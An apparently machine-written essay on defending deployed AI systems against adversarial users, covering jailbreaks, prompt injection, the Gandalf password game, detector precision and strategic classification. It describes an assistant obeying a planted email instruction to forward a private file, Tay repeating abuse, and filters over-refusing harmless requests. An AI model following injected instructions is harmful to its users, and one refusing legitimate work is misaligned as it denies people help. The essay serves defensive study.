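# Keeping deployed AI systems useful when users try to exploit them: principles from protocol and mechanism design

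## Why AI systems fail once users try to exploit them

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff choose the inputs they test it on, but after the release its users choose them. Most users want help with something ordinary. Adversarial users try to get the system to provide what its operator means to withhold, or to use it against other people. They study its answers to learn which safeguards are stopping them (trained refusals, filters, access rules, account bans) and look for ways around them. The operator has to hold them off while still serving everyone else. Two older fields are relevant to this problem. Protocol designers write message-exchange rules that keep working when some of the parties misbehave, and mechanism designers study how self-interested people act under a given set of rules.

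Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is an early example of an AI system that failed when users exploited it. It imitated the style of a teenage girl, and Microsoft meant it to pick up language from the people who talked to it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), a post on the message board 4chan linked to the account within hours and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay would repeat any sentence on request, and it later reused some of what users had sent it when answering innocent questions. Within 16 hours Tay had sent more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive, and Microsoft suspended the account.

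Microsoft blamed the failure of its Twitter chatbot Tay on a "coordinated effort by some users" (TechRadar, *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*), but that explains only part of it. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) reports that Tay gave an obscene reply with hardly any provocation, and cites an expert who thought simple word filters would have helped. The computer scientist Kris Hammond told the Los Angeles Times, "I can’t believe they didn’t see this coming" (*Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online*, 2016). Microsoft did have some reason for confidence, because millions of people in China had been using XiaoIce, its similar chatbot, since 2014, often with affection (Santa Clara University, *A Tale of Two Chatbots*). But those users were a poor guide to what a hostile crowd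 on Twitter would do. Tay's successor, Zo, avoided the same fate by breaking off conversations about politics and religion, which also shut out people who had a harmless reason to raise them.

### What a test on sampled inputs can miss

In an ordinary safety test, developers run a fixed set of prompts, score the answers and count the failures. They use the count to estimate how often the model would fail on more prompts from the same source. Even this estimate is unreliable if failures are rare and the set is small.

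Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how little. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or only once in 2,000, and runs 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set called AdvBench. A model with the higher rate will get through all 520 without a harmful answer about 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate about 77% of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the worse model by 0.59/0.77, which is again about 0.77. Someone who began at even odds ends up still giving the worse model a 44% chance. In general, if *p* is the higher failure rate and *r* is the lower rate as a fraction of it, a clean result on *n* independent prompts multiplies the odds by a factor τ or less when

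*n* ≥ −ln τ / (*p*(1 − *r*)), approximately.

Cutting the odds tenfold in this example (τ = 0.1) takes about 4,600 prompts. The same cut takes only 458 prompts when the two possible failure rates are one in 100 and one in 200, so Kaur defends such tests for common harms and doubts them only for rare ones.

Rare harms matter because deployed systems answer so many requests. A service that answers a million requests a day and fails once in 2,000 produces 500 harmful answers daily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small trial and then reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. They could forecast some such failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, by measuring how likely each test query was to bring out the bad behaviour and extrapolating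 from the worst ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adds that, because answers vary by chance, a model may answer the same prompt safely nearly every time but harmfully on rare occasions, so a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

Testing on more prompts would fix the small sample size, but adversarial users would still not draw their inputs from the developer's source. They pick inputs *because* the system fails on them. If one possible input in a million defeats a safeguard, a random sample will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it for others. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that random samples can give optimistic estimates where deliberate probing exposes weaknesses, and concludes that the right choice depends on the purpose of the test.

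AI systems can perform much worse against an adversary than they do in ordinary use. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR.AI describe an extreme case in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The opponent used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. KataGo had an exploitable weakness despite its strong average play, even though the whole purpose of a Go program is to withstand an opponent. More recently, *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested language models that search for information on small artificial internets, and compared their accuracy on a standard version and an adversarially curated one. OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and its older o3 from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models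 also became more overconfident in their wrong answers. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the scores are out of date, but a developer who had seen only the standard scores would have had no warning of the drop.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and gaming

People exploit AI systems in several ways, and the defences differ because the culprit and the victim differ.

In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In one well-known type, the user presents a forbidden request as part of a story, hoping the model will treat it as fiction. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) describes how online communities shared such tricks, how OpenAI patched many of them, and how new variants kept appearing. By the spring of 2025, jailbreaking had become much harder, but determined experts could still do it.

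The victim of prompt injection is usually the user. An attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward a private file to a stranger, and the assistant follows it. The user may never notice.

Users can game a score or ranking without breaking any safeguard. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to rank job applications, and applicants learn that certain phrases raise their rank, so they add them. Every application may be truthful, but the ranking now measures who has heard about the phrases.

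An adaptive attacker, who learns from the system's responses and adjusts to its defences, can be behind any of these. A refusal helps such an attacker by showing where the boundary is, and a list of last year's attacks is a poor guide to what they will try next.

### What protocol designers learned about misbehaving parties

A protocol is a fixed set of rules for how parties send, check and answer messages. Its designers cannot choose who will use it or how honestly, and anyone who runs a public AI system is in roughly the same position.

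As Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, August Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the whole system, so its security must lie in the key alone. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also gives a wider reading, which suits AI systems better than the original, that every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

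An operator can quickly change the threshold at which a safety classifier (a smaller model that flags harmful-looking requests or answers) steps in, but it can't quickly fix a weakness in the main model's training. If security depends on nobody finding that weakness, one discovery does lasting damage. Concealment also protects less than it seems to, because attackers can perfect their methods on freely downloadable models before trying them on a company's guarded one, as AI Frontiers notes. The comparison with ciphers is limited because a cipher has a short random key, and cryptographers can reason about what an enemy without the key can do. A language model has no equivalent. It is still prudent to assume that the enemy knows the system, but that assumption doesn't tell the operator what will keep the system safe when the enemy does.

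Protocol designers have disagreed more about which messages to accept. Generations of programmers learned the advice of Jon Postel, one of the early architects of the Internet. The standards body IETF (1989) worded it in its requirements for Internet hosts as "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". A program written to handle four error codes, for example, should not break when it receives a fifth. In the same passage, the IETF also tells programmers to assume a network full of "malevolent entities" that send messages designed to do the worst possible harm.

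Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) argued in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that programmers had misread the principle and made the Internet less secure. They drew on the theory of computation. A program that receives messages has to recognise the valid ones and reject the rest, which it can do reliably if the message format is simple. Beyond a certain complexity the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can separate valid from malicious input in every case, however much it is tested. They therefore advised programmers to keep formats simple and "be definite about what you accept". A chatbot departs sharply from that advice, because it accepts any text and no grammar marks off the hostile part. Developers can still apply the advice at the edges of the system, for instance to the commands that a model sends to other software. Sassaman and his co-authors also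 warned against trusting data because of who sent it. This applies directly to prompt injection, because an email from a trusted colleague may quote a stranger's planted instructions.

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) accept that software should survive defects and attacks, but they object to tolerating messages that the rules never provided for, because the harm builds up slowly. When programs accept faulty input without complaint, nobody has a reason to correct the fault. Other programs come to depend on it, and eventually every new program has to copy it. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some widely used servers broke off the connection if the opening message ended with an empty field. The rules allowed such a message, but web client developers had to avoid sending it. Thomson and Schinazi recommend "active maintenance", in which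 people keep revising the rules and the software together, and programs report an error openly when they meet something undefined, so that someone fixes it.

This argument is based on experience with Internet protocols, not on an experiment. The Internet Architecture Board approved the document broadly but not unanimously, amid concerns about how widely the guidance applies. The document excludes software that nobody can update. A company can update a model it hosts but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

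Strictness also does more harm in a chatbot than in a network protocol. A programmer whose message fails can read the specification and fix the program, but a nurse whose question about an overdose is wrongly blocked by a filter has no specification to read. Reporting errors openly is also awkward, because an explanation that helps the nurse rephrase may help an attacker do the same. The argument for maintenance therefore carries over best, since users will build on small, known ways around the safeguards if the operator leaves them in place.

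### Predicting what people will do under a rule

Mechanism designers try to anticipate problems rather than fix them afterward through maintenance. Before adopting a rule, they ask what self-interested people will do once it is in force. For Tay, the answer would have been easy to find, because anyone could make the bot repeat anything in public, at no cost and under a false name. The game developer Zoë Quinn said at the time that designers have failed if they never ask how others could use their product to hurt someone, IEEE Spectrum reports.

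Spam filtering illustrates this reasoning. An email operator picks a rule for blocking junk mail, and spammers then adapt to it. Game theorists call the side that commits first the leader and the side that responds the follower. Suppose the operator is choosing between two rules, with invented figures. A word filter blocks 90% of last month's spam, but only 20% once spammers change their wording, which takes them minutes. A rule based on the sender's record blocks only 70% of last month's spam, but it still blocks 60% after spammers adapt, because a good record takes time and money to build. A leader who anticipates the spammers' response picks the sender rule, even though the word filter does better in a test on stored mail.

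Let *f* be the filter, *x* the mail that people send now, and *b*(*f*) the mail they will send once they adapt to *f*. Testing on stored mail measures the filter's value *U*(*f*, *x*), but the operator should care about *U*(*f*, *b*(*f*)). Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification.

The hard part is estimating *b*(*f*). The operator needs to know what attackers want and how much effort or money each change of approach takes, and it may guess wrong. The people who attacked Tay made no money, so a forecast based only on profit would have missed them. Honest people also respond to rules. A shop whose newsletters keep landing in the spam folder will reword them, and a filter that doesn't account for this may penalize the wrong senders. The order of play can also change. An operator that releases a model and never updates it moves first, and attackers can take as long as they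 like to respond, but an operator that monitors how people use the model and updates its safeguards can respond to the attackers in turn.

### The order of the work

An operator first has to define success, counting both the legitimate users served and the attacks stopped. Otherwise, a chatbot that refuses every difficult subject will look successful. The operator then chooses rules based on how people are likely to respond to them. Some attacks will get past any rules, so the operator also limits the damage a successful attack can do and varies the system's checks so that an attack that works in one place does not work everywhere. It then tests these defences against people who adapt to them. Because both the system and its attackers can change after a test, the operator has to repeat the tests after release and watch for changes in user behaviour between them. When something breaks, the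 operator repairs it, which may mean adjusting a filter or withdrawing a model for a time, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The operator then tests again, because the repair has changed the system.

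## Measuring security and usefulness together

Making an AI system harder to attack costs money and usually reduces its accuracy, so an operator should first decide whether it is worth doing. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025, first posted in 2023), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that for most companies it isn't, at least for now. Training a robust model, one that outsiders cannot reliably force to misbehave, can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model, and the result usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

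They offer a simple break-even calculation. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A* on normal inputs, and a share *p* of all inputs are attacks that always fool it. A robust version is equally accurate on attacks and normal inputs, but that accuracy is *A* − *z*. If all errors are equally bad, the two models perform equally well when *z* = *pA*. When the ordinary model is 95% accurate on normal inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building, even if the extra training is free.

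The answer changes a great deal when attacks do more harm than ordinary errors. If a successful attack does *k* times as much harm, the same reasoning gives *z* = *kpA*/(1 − *p* + *kp*). With *k* = 10, the robust version in the example could lose almost nine points of accuracy and still be the better choice. Raff and colleagues accept this point and illustrate it with loans. An honest person who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster moves the money out of reach.

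Raff and his co-authors would rather reduce the number of attacks by other means. An operator can require a credit card to sign up, add handwritten rules, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. Staff can also check a random sample of outputs by hand to get an upper limit for *p*. In one of the paper's cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff's team recommends registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would have helped more than a better face model.

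Several exceptions to the argument matter here. Raff and his co-authors exclude governments, banks, companies whose models other firms build into their own products, and software that attackers can take apart at home, such as antivirus programs. The argument also fits public chatbots badly. They rate attacks through ordinary access as realistic in their risk table, which is based on judgement rather than measured rates. Their eight case studies leave out attacks carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay, and many jailbreaks are of that kind. An operator whose model only sorts internal documents probably doesn't need a way to compare defences, but one that serves the public does.

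### Scoring a defence on attackers and users

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn et al., 2025), by researchers at the AI security company Lakera, proposes a way to score defences on security and usefulness together. Their model is the Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model (D-SEC).

D-SEC measures a defence separately on attackers and legitimate users. It counts whole sessions instead of single prompts, because an attacker learns from each reply and tries again. The defence succeeds against an attacker only if it stops every attempt in the session, and a user's session counts as completed only if the defence blocks none of it. This makes the measure of usefulness stricter too, since a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate messages, independently of one another, will interrupt about 18% of twenty-message sessions.

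Let *Q* be the share of attackers who fail and *R* the share of user sessions completed. The developer picks the defence with the highest

*V* = (1 − *w*)*Q* + *wR*,

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on usefulness (the paper writes it as λ). Suppose defence A has *Q* = 0.90 and *R* = 0.99, while defence B has *Q* = 0.97 and *R* = 0.90. At *w* = 0.5, A wins by 0.945 to 0.935. At *w* = 0.2, B wins by 0.956 to 0.918. The two are level at *w* = 0.4375, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about which defence to use.

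Choosing *w* is difficult because *Q* and *R* are shares of groups that may differ greatly in size. If one session in 1,000 comes from an attacker, a one-point fall in *R* affects about 1,000 times as many sessions as a one-point rise in *Q*. An operator that sets *w* = 0.5 therefore treats one successful attacker as about as bad as 1,000 interrupted users, and at *w* = 0.2 the figure is about 4,000. These figures are easier to debate than *w* itself. A company might accept them to block help with a biological weapon but not to block a rude poem. Pfister and colleagues count all successful attacks as equally severe, but they suggest that practitioners weight them.

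The formula can also show when a disagreement about *w* doesn't matter. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) compares AI agents that rely on instructions alone with a design that puts separate controls on what an agent may do. Attempts to bypass the rules succeeded in 89.8% of cases with instructions alone and in 7.7% with the controls. The share of harmless requests left undone was 3.3% with instructions alone and 11.1% with the controls. If those case-level rates stand in for *Q* and *R*, the controlled design scores higher unless *w* is above about 0.91. The comparison is rough because the two systems faced different numbers of cases and repetitions, but the gap is large enough that the result would hold even with considerable error.

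### The Gandalf experiment

Pfister and colleagues tested their ideas with Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. Players have to enter the password to move on, so nobody needs to judge whether an attack worked. A randomised version ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users across 36,286 sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and to one of three settings: a general chatbot, a tool that summarises text, or a chatbot limited to one topic.

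There were six levels of defence. Players began with no defence and then a short instruction to keep the password secret. Those who got through met three stronger defences in random order, and finally all three at once. To measure the cost to legitimate users, the researchers ran 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts through the general setting, along with 60 borderline prompts that they wrote themselves. The borderline prompts were harmless but looked suspicious, such as questions about how to protect a password. These are the results for GPT-4 as a general chatbot:

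| Defence | Average attempts by players who succeeded | False positives, ordinary prompts | False positives, borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | – | – |
| Short instruction | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Word check | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Second model call that checks the exchange | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long, detailed instruction | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Last three combined | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

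The word check did badly on borderline prompts because it rejected any message that contained "password" or "secret". The table is not a fair ranking of types of defence, since the researchers put more work into the long instruction than into the second model call. The averages also leave out everyone who gave up, and only players who had beaten the earlier levels reached the last one.

Chatbots with narrower tasks were harder to attack. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general chatbot, 1.37 against the single-topic chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser, and the order was the same for the other two models. Narrowing the task did not help every defence. With GPT-4o-mini, the word check defeated 66% of attackers in the general setting but only 41% in the single-topic one. More importantly, the researchers ran their harmless prompts only in the general setting,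 so they did not measure how narrowing the task would affect users who want something outside it.

The defences also caught different attacks. The researchers took the last prompt from each session in the general and single-topic settings, removed those that the short instruction already stopped, and ran the rest against each of the three stronger defences. Blocking a message when any of the three flagged it stopped 87% of these attacks but let through only 62% of the borderline user prompts. Blocking only when all three flagged it let through 99% of those prompts but stopped only 14.5% of the attacks. At *w* = 0.5, the best rule for combining the three scored 0.79, compared with 0.75 for blocking on any flag and 0.57 for requiring all three. Layers can overlap much more than this. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that one guard model provided nearly all the protection in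 a set it examined.

Ending a session after three flags can stop attackers even when their final prompt would get past every defence. The researchers looked at sessions in which the winning prompt had done so, and counted how many of the attacker's earlier prompts had been flagged. With the combined defence, a three-flag limit would have ended 75% of those sessions before the winning prompt, because most players needed to experiment and their failed attempts were flagged.

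The limit affects some users much more than others. The researchers' formula, with GPT-4's false-positive rates for the combined defence, gives a user who sends ten ordinary messages about a 99.9% chance of staying under three flags. The chance falls to about 49% for a user who sends ten borderline messages, as a security trainer might well do. The 75% figure is probably too high for a limit that people know about, because the players in these replayed sessions had no reason to avoid flags or to start again under a new account.

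Some of the harm to users did not involve refusals. With the long defensive instruction, GPT-4's median answer to harmless prompts was about 15% shorter than without a defence, and the content changed too. With the short instruction, the median answer was about 2% shorter. Length is only a rough sign of quality, but an operator that counts only refusals would miss these changes.

These results may not carry over fully to other settings. A password is a single short secret that a model either reveals or doesn't, whereas dangerous advice comes in degrees. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. When the researchers replayed prompts on the newer GPT-4o, the long instruction produced no false positives on the borderline set, so defenses may now reduce usefulness less in some cases. That set has only 60 prompts, so the 26.3% false-positive rate in the table could plausibly be anywhere from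 16% to 40%. The experiment also didn't include real users with real tasks; the researchers built the longer user sessions statistically from single prompts. The exact percentages matter less than the method, which an operator can repeat with its own traffic.

### Other costs to legitimate users

Defences can also make a model less accurate or slower. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals, accuracy and computing cost for 11 defences on six small open models. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering it, cut the share of unsafe requests that Mistral accepted from 28% to 1%, but raised the share of safe prompts containing sensitive words that it refused from 0.4% to 81%. Another defence, LlamaGuard, left Llama's score on school mathematics unchanged at 81% but lowered its score on health questions from 53% to 15%, a loss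 that a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a much simpler defence for general-purpose assistants, a filter that rejects text with unusual statistical patterns. It needs little compute and hardly affects accuracy on their benchmarks, but their own results are a strong reason not to use it. With the filter, 43% to 45% of ordinary requests were refused on every model, and on most models almost as many unsafe requests got through as with no defence. Judging a defence on accuracy and compute without counting refusals can be as misleading as counting only the attacks it blocks.

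Ready-made guard classifiers have the same problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found none that did well at both blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones. The LlamaGuard family blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed 78% to 96% of harmful ones. One of the stricter models missed 51% of harmful prompts and blocked 34% of harmless ones.

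The best evidence about usefulness comes from real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models that runs a lightweight check on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. It refused 0.05% of production traffic and added 3.5% to computing costs. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so false positives made up a smaller share of traffic. Some groups of users can still fare much worse than the average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed roughly 8% of the tasks in one benchmark index to an older model, and that most of these were science questions. Operators should therefore report *R* separately for groups such as biologists and security researchers, whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

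### Mistaking attempts for attackers

A low attack success rate per attempt can be a high one per attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops 99.9% of attacks can therefore still let most persistent attackers through.

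Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how repeated tries can change the result for Llama 2, an old open model. They sent it 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and it gave no harmful answers on a single try. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, with the same wording and a standard randomness setting, a model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

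The choice of judge also affects the result. A cruder test, which counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%, although some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. For one type of jailbreak, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% with the crude test and 2.7% with the model judge. Many of the supposed successes on one model only restated the request. More attempts also create more chances for a faulty judge to record a false success, so an attack success rate means little without both the number of attempts and how they were judged.

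The formula's assumption of equal, independent attempts often fails. Suppose the average success rate is 0.1%. If every harmful request has that rate, 1,000 attempts will succeed on 63% of requests. But if 1% of requests succeed one time in ten and the others never do, the average is the same and 1,000 attempts will succeed on only 1% of requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by estimating how success rates vary between requests. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds within *n* attempts, they predict the share for a larger number *N* as

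*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*))(*n*/*N*)^α.

The exponent α comes from the test data. When α is small, many requests are very hard to crack, so further attempts add little. For example, if attackers succeed on 40% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, they should succeed on about 76% within 1,000. When the method used 100 attempts per request to predict the result at 1,000, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a developer who ranks attacks by single attempts can focus on the wrong threat.

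Figures from a commercial model show the same departure from the simple formula. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 Anthropic published results for prompt-injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a single rate for the model would not have described either use accurately. Newer models may do better. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

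A public challenge gave a more encouraging result. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a test assistant, also running Opus 4.6, that held a secret and read email from anyone. After about 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. This is good evidence that the assistant resists casual attackers. But even if the attempts were independent and equally skilled, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of 0.05% per attempt, which would give an attacker with 1,000 attempts a 39% chance of obtaining the secret.

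### Forgetting how rare attackers are

Operators can also misread a detector that looks accurate. Suppose one session in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a detector catches 95% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate sessions. In 100,000 sessions, 100 belong to attackers, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate sessions, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags (about 9%) are correct.

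In general, if π is the share of sessions that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate sessions it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

Catching the last 5% of attackers would barely change the result in the example. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag just under 0.1% of legitimate sessions, down from 1%.

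Test sets often hide this problem because they contain far too many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki also trained a detector, which scored 0.879 on AUROC, a measure of how often a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless case (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. The formula implies that about 80% of the same detector's alerts would be correct on a test set that was half attacks.

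Precision also depends on the proportion of harmless sessions that resemble attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only this proportion, keeping the attack rate at 2%, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A test set full of easy harmless cases will therefore overstate a detector's precision even if the share of attacks is realistic.

It is better to set the highest acceptable false-positive rate first, then measure how many attacks the detector catches within that limit. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used limits as low as 0.1% because harmless prompts far outnumber jailbreaks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) recommends checking the actual false-positive rate on realistic traffic and reporting detection rates separately for each attack family, since a good average can hide a family that the detector misses.

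Precision should also determine what happens after a flag. In the example with one attacker in 1,000 sessions, banning every flagged account would punish more than ten legitimate users for each attacker. Sending the flagged sessions to a slower, more accurate check would briefly delay those users.

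## Setting rules that are not worth gaming

A detector deals with abuse after someone has attempted it. An operator can also choose rules that make abuse not worth attempting, so that fewer people try it.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a general model of the problem that the spam filter illustrated. Its first example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

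In their model, the operator publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people according to their features *x*. Each person can change those features to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and picks the *y* that maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *f*(*y*) is the value of the resulting decision to that person. In other words, people change their features when acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. The operator wants to judge people by their original features.

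### Who pays for a stricter cut-off

Suppose an AI provider scores applicants from 0 to 10 for access to a model with fewer restrictions, and wants to accept everyone whose honest score is at least 5. Each applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 0.5 for each point they fake, so people will fake up to 2 points. If the provider publishes a cut-off of 5, everyone with an honest score of 3 or more gets in. To accept only those with an honest score of at least 5, it has to set the cut-off at 7.

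This harms honest users with scores between 5 and 7. Someone at 6 has to spend 0.5 to inflate a score that was already good enough, and someone at 5 has to spend 1, which is the full value of access. Those who refuse to inflate their scores don't get in. Applicants above 7 don't have to spend anything.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted the "social burden". They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, any rule that performs better than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger burden. But an operator can raise the cut-off only partway. If applicants in the example are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a cut-off of 7 imposes an average burden of 0.2 on qualified people, and a cut-off of 6 imposes a quarter of that, 0.05. The cut-off of 6 lets in unqualified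 people with scores between 4 and 5, half as many as a cut-off of 5 would.

The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and her co-authors examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. When a lender raises its cut-off to guard against gaming, the gap between the two groups' burdens grows. The scores are real, but the size of the gap depends on a simple assumption about how hard it is to gain each extra point.

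*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies groups that face different costs of gaming a rule. Suppose faking a point costs 0.5 for applicants with professional help and 1 for everyone else. With a cut-off of 6.5, applicants with help can get in with a true score of 4.5, while the others need 5.5. The score they should need is 5, so the provider wrongly accepts some applicants with help and wrongly rejects some without it. The paper shows that this pattern is general when an operator has to apply one rule to both groups.

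They found cases in which paying part of the disadvantaged group's costs leaves both groups worse off. In the example, suppose the provider starts with a cut-off of 6, then pays half of the disadvantaged group's costs. Everyone can now fake 2 points, so the provider raises the cut-off to 7. It no longer makes mistakes, but no applicant gains, and some in both groups lose. A member of the disadvantaged group with an honest score of 6 used to get in free and now pays 0.5. In the other group, qualified applicants with honest scores below 7 pay more than before, and applicants with honest scores between 4 and 5 lose their places.

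### Making abuse unprofitable with spot checks

A higher cut-off makes everyone near it pay, whereas a check mostly affects people who are cheating. Let *g* be what a user gains from undetected abuse, *L* what the user loses if caught, and *p* the probability of detection. Abuse brings in *g* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so it stops paying when

*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

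With *g* = 10 and *L* = 90, the operator needs to catch 10% of abuse. If a banned user can replace the account for 5, the ban costs them only that much, so *L* falls to 5 and the operator needs to catch 67%.

The formula assumes that a user who is caught also loses the gain, as when a bank spots a false document and refuses the loan. A chatbot's operator often discovers the abuse after the model has already answered. The user then keeps *g*, and the condition becomes *p* ≥ *g*/*L*. With *g* = 10 and *L* = 5, no amount of checking is enough, because a user who is always caught still gains more than they lose. Such an operator has to check before the answer goes out or make users lose more when they are banned.

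*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds spot checks to the model of Hardt and colleagues, along with an honest way to get the same result. In one example, earning a credential lowers a loan applicant's payoff by 0.6, while overstating some assets lowers it by 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1, and a caught applicant ends up 2 worse off than an accepted one. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, faking lowers the expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. At 40% the reduction is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant switches at 20%. Without the honest route, faking would remain worthwhile until detection reached 40%, so giving people a legitimate way to get what they want can halve the checking needed. It does not deter people whose goals no legitimate route would serve.

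Checks also flag honest users by mistake. Suppose the share of honest users wrongly flagged is one hundredth of the detection rate. If cheap replacement accounts force the operator to detect 67% of abuse instead of 10%, that share rises from 0.1% to 0.67%, almost seven times as many honest users. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's basic model, the best level of checking is the lowest one that deters abuse, because checking more would only flag more honest users. When users differ in what they stand to lose, some will keep cheating even at the best level, so some remaining abuse doesn't prove that the checks have failed.

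An operator can get the same deterrence from fewer checks and a harsher penalty. With *g* = 10, a 1% chance of losing 990 deters as well as a 10% chance of losing 90. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer fewer checks and harsher penalties, since checks cost money and harsher penalties add almost no expense. Someone who counts that harm would check more and punish less. A permanent ban without appeal costs an AI company little, but a wrongly banned researcher may lose months of work.

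### Identity checks, deposits, limits and graduated access

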